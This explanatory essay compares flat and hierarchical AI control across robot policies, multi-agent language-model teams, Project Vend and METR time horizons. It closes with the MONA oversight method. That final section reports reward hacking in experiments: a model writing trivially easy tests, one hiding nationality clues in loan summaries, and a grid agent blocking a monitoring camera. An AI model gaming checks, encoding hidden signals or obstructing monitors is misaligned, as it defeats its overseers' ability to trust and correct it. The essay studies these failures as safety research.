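*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared robots with and without a manager. The controller was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The manager was a vision-language model, which takes images and text but produces only text. It used the images and the overall task to write one short command at a time, such as "pick up the banana", and the VLA followed each command until a termination condition was met.

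The flat version passed the whole task directly to the same VLA. Short tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, were about as long as the VLA's training examples. Long tasks combined several of these, and reasoning tasks described objects indirectly, for example as something a monkey can eat. Each kind had five simulated tasks, and each task had 200 trials of up to two minutes. A real two-armed robot also had to put fruit on plates of the matching colour.

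| Version | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruits placed correctly by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple manager | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best manager | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The simple manager made no difference on short tasks, where there was nothing to divide up. On long tasks, it helped with more than accumulated small errors. Four of the five long tasks require moving two objects, and the other requires moving three. If every move succeeded 69.6% of the time, as the short tasks did, a robot would complete about 45% of the long tasks. The flat VLA completed only 25%, so it apparently failed partly because of the longer instructions themselves. The same calculation for the best manager predicts 58%, but it reached 67%, probably because a manager can detect a failed move and repeat the instruction,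 as happened when the real robot misplaced a fruit.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why flat VLAs struggle with long tasks, and both concern how the networks are trained. The networks learn mostly from short recordings, and learning to produce movements often damages the underlying model's reasoning ability. The flat robot in this study was a controller for short tasks that was given a long one, so it was a weaker baseline than a flat policy trained on long tasks.

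The gap between 25.3% and 67.1% also overstates the effect of the hierarchy. In simulation, the best system received information from the simulator about which objects were touching, and used it to describe the scene to the manager and to judge whether a command had succeeded. It also had notes from earlier attempts at the same task. The flat VLA and the simple manager had none of this help, so the rise from 25.3% to 40.6% is a fairer measure of what the division itself contributes. On the real robot, the best system worked from camera images alone and still placed 12 fruits, compared with 3 for the flat version. That difference is large even for five trials, but the best system's lead of three fruits over the simple manager could easily be chance.

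### What makes a manager useful?

The rule for returning control to the manager affected how many of the long tasks the robot completed. It completed 43.5% when the manager predicted in advance how long each command would take, 52.4% when control returned every eight seconds, and 57.4% when a detector checked whether the command had succeeded. This detector again used information from the simulator. Random errors in 10% of its judgements did no harm, but performance fell sharply when it often reported success too early, because the manager then moved on while the object was still on the table.

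When the manager made decisions at fixed intervals, shorter intervals generally helped but required more calls to a large model. Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of 4 to 8 seconds. Their scenes stayed still while the manager made each decision, and they didn't study delays, so their results don't reflect the time that layers are usually said to save.

A larger manager did no better. The smallest of three managers completed 48.7% of the long tasks when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it could reason first, while the largest, which always reasons first, completed 53.1%. The controller's size mattered more. Increasing the VLA from one billion parameters to three billion raised success from 41.3% to 52.4%. Extra training on simulated examples reduced the smaller VLA's success to 7.5%, probably because it became worse at following slightly reworded instructions, so even a good manager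 could do little with it.

The main result held up with different models and a different set of simulated tasks. The success rate was 43.3% for the flat version, 70.0% with a simple manager and 83.8% with the best one. But these tasks suited a manager, because each one required two moves and described both objects indirectly.

Hu and colleagues say that a "perfect" VLA, which could complete any task directly from the original instruction, would make hierarchy almost meaningless. This agrees with the theorem on flat policies. They think a more realistic future controller would be very reliable at short commands but not at long or indirect ones. To imitate it, they wrote a scripted controller that carried out suitable commands almost perfectly and did nothing if it couldn't parse a command. With the full manager, this robot completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. With worse managers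 it completed fewer, and in the worst case almost none. The controller was written so that it needed something to supply short commands, so the test can't show whether future controllers will have the same limitation.

### One model in both roles

A single network can also write the subtasks and carry them out. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe such a network, built by the company Physical Intelligence. It controls wheeled robots with two arms that clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data, with some jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the network first writes a subtask such as "pick up pillow" and then produces movements for it:

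$$\pi(a,\hat\ell \mid o,\ell) = \pi(a \mid o,\hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o,\ell)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ is the overall task, $\hat\ell$ is the subtask and $a$ is a short sequence of movements. The movements depend on the overall task only through the subtask. The network updates the subtask less often than the movements.

The subtask and movement steps in π0.5 share most of their parameters, but the researchers could replace the subtask step while keeping the movement step. In one version, the language model GPT-4 chose the subtasks, and in another a human expert did. If the test is whether an engineer could swap the manager out, π0.5 has something very close to a separate manager.

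The most informative version skipped the subtask step at run time and passed the overall task straight to the movement step, but its training still included examples labelled with subtasks. Black and colleagues report that it came second only to the full system. A version with neither the subtask step nor those training examples did significantly worse. Writing out the subtask during the job therefore helped, but much of the benefit came from learning about subtasks in training. Similarly, Zhou and Kao's flat policy used subgoals in training and no longer needed them afterwards. Black and colleagues' network may still have formed subgoals internally, but they didn't test for this.

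The full π0.5 system did better than the version in which a human expert chose the subtasks, and the version in which GPT-4 chose them did worst. GPT-4 had a description of the task and a list of common subtasks, but no training on the robot's data. Knowing what a particular controller can do seems to be a large part of a manager's job. The notes from earlier attempts in the DeepMind study also support this, since they summarised which commands worked and raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%.

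A manager can also introduce mistakes. Black and colleagues report that the subtask step is sometimes easily distracted, so the robot opens and closes a drawer several times while putting things away.

### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. In one kind, a manager divided the task among workers, checked their findings and combined them. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks) and gave the single agents and every team the same tools and task instructions.

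| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent | Manager and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

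The simple average over the six benchmarks is 45.5% for one agent and about 44% with a manager, but results with a manager are much better in finance and much worse in Minecraft.

In the finance tasks, one worker could study company filings while another looked at regulation and a third at the business itself. A single agent had to do this in sequence and often didn't search widely enough. But most of the gain didn't depend on a manager. Workers that never communicated succeeded about 55% of the time, with a program simply joining their answers together. Workers that debated as equals reached 60.9%. Workers with a manager did only a little better, at 63.1%, so the main advantage was probably having several agents search at once.

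The Minecraft tasks offered no such opportunity. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The managed team assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory to another, although looking up a recipe takes one step and everyone could see the inventory. The extra messages used up effort that the agents needed for the task.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the table, the manager does slightly or much worse on all three benchmarks above that level. It also does worse on Terminal-Bench, which is below it, so a low starting score isn't enough to make a manager worthwhile. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than it looks, because there are only six benchmarks, and the term for the threshold in their model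 is no longer clearly significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

It is also unclear whether the single agents and the teams used equal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues say they matched total tokens, the words or parts of words a model processes, at about 4,800 per trial. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 with a manager. Success rates were almost equal, so if token use was equal too, these figures should have been nearly the same. If managed teams used about three times as many tokens, the comparison favoured them, and some of their gain in finance may have come from the extra computation.

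*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) shows why total token use matters more than use per agent. In its web-development tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew beyond that size. A manager might therefore seem to make each worker more efficient while increasing the number of tokens used for the whole job.

The single agents in Kim and colleagues' study took only about seven turns on average. In such a short task, a manager mainly divides up work, and agents have little time to lose track of a long-term goal. The results are therefore better evidence about teamwork than about agency over hours or days. Kim and colleagues also used models from 2025 or earlier and didn't adjust the instructions for each kind of team.

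In one of the smaller experiments, which mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, teams with strong workers and a weak manager beat teams with weak workers and a strong manager. This result held for all three companies' models and matches the robot study's finding about where ability is most useful.

### Can training make the division useful?

Longer sequences of actions are a better test of whether a manager keeps an agent on course. In *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), language models imitated students using educational software. One simulation was a physics game in which students run tug-of-war contests, with up to 185 actions per session. The model had to behave like a particular type of student throughout, such as one who repeats tests without exploring much.

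In the two-level version, a planner read the description of the student and planned the next segment of the session. A second component chose each action from that plan, without reading the description. The flat version read the description and a running summary before every action. Both versions used the same eight-billion-parameter model. Radmehr and colleagues report that the two-level version consistently matched the assigned type of student better, both in the physics game and in a simulated pharmacy.

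This is some evidence that a manager can prevent drift, because the flat version had the long-term description at every step and still followed it less well. However, the planner and the action component each had their own extra training parameters, and the planner made extra calls to the model. Imitating a student is also different from achieving a distant goal, since a faithful imitation of a bad student should fail.

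In other cases, training undoes the division of work between roles. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a system for mathematics problems in which one role plans and another calculates. Both roles use the same network with different instructions. Both contributed substantially to the solution before training, but afterwards the calculating role often returned blank output or copied the plan, and the planning role did almost all the work.

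The problem arose partly because the training rule divides the learning signal by the number of turns in a conversation. Suppose two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six. If their turns are otherwise equally informative, each turn of the short conversation gets three times as much weight. Training therefore favours solutions in which the two roles hardly interact. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

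Accuracy on 500 problems was 75.0% before this training and 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. The collapse resembles what happens in option-critic when one option takes over the whole task. Designing a system with a planner and a worker doesn't ensure that training will keep both useful.

### A chief executive for a vending machine

Anthropic tried a manager in a real business, though not in a controlled experiment. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude models, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office with help from Andon Labs. In the first phase it lost money, partly because customers could easily talk it into discounts. For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set business targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

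Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credit doubled, which also cost the shop money. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

The shop's finances improved, but Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of Seymour, the chief executive. It gave more credit to stricter procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The models, tools and procedures also changed, so nobody can tell how much difference Seymour made. The case does illustrate a problem with using one language model to supervise another. If both give in to customers too easily, the manager will approve many of the mistakes it is supposed to prevent.

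### Longer tasks with a simple loop

The research organisation METR measures the task length at which AI agents fail half the time. It defines task length as the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than that.

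What this growth can tell us about managers depends on the software that ran the models. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), most models ran in the same simple loop, in which one model issued commands to a computer, read the results and continued. The software shortened the history if it became too long. Some later measurements used a more elaborate loop called Triframe, in which a model gives advice, proposes several actions and rates them before one is carried out. Neither loop has a slow component that holds the goal and assigns subtasks to faster ones.

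Much of the increase therefore seems to have come from better models running in a loop without a separate manager. A single model can now handle much longer tasks than it used to, although a manager might have extended the horizon further. The agents may still act hierarchically, since a model can write itself a plan and follow it for many steps.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this software often determines what the model remembers, which tools it can use, when it tries again and when it stops. The same model can be reliable with one setup and unstable with another. The software does some of what a manager might otherwise do, such as ending a failed attempt, but it doesn't usually choose subgoals. A fair comparison between one agent and a managed team would have to give both equally good software.

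*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also gives a reason largely unrelated to performance for keeping such control outside the model. People can inspect and change rules in ordinary software more easily than they can change what a network has learned. The drawback is that everything the model contributes has to pass through a narrow channel of text and commands.

### Leaving foresight to an overseer

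A designer might likewise keep an agent's training short-sighted for safety, even if a longer horizon would make the agent more capable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to do this. The method is meant to prevent an agent from learning a series of steps that earns high reward in a way its designers didn't intend and might not notice.

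MONA trains each action on $r_t + A_t$, its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, instead of the usual discounted sum of later rewards. The overseer may be a person or another AI system. The approval $A_t$ reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run, which the overseer has to judge before seeing what the action leads to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded according to whether the program passed those tests. Suppose its programs pass trivial tests 100% of the time and demanding ones 60% of the time. Ordinary training then favours trivial tests, since they bring more reward at the next step. An overseer who reads only the tests might score the trivial ones 0.2 and the demanding ones 0.9, so MONA favours demanding tests. The model still has an incentive to write a program that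 passes, because that reward comes immediately after the second step.

The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model earned more reward by writing tests that were too easy, while its programs became less correct. MONA avoided this. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. The reward was based on past decisions that were biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to put hidden clues about nationality in the summary, but MONA didn't.

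The third experiment was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task after the first box went in. The agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box so it could push in more. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as intended, and so earned less of the measured reward.

The overseer in MONA has a longer horizon than the agent's training, but it sets no subgoals while the agent is working and can't override its actions, so it isn't a manager in the usual sense. After training, the agent can run without the overseer, as a flat policy. It may still act for the sake of distant results if the overseer approved the steps that lead to them.

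MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, and if the overseer bases its approval on the eventual outcome, the agent again has a reason to manipulate that outcome. The agent also loses some ability. Suppose the delivery robot could save twenty minutes by taking a strange detour past the railway station. With ordinary training, it could discover this from the delivery times alone, but with MONA it would learn the detour only if the overseer could recognise beforehand that it was a good idea.
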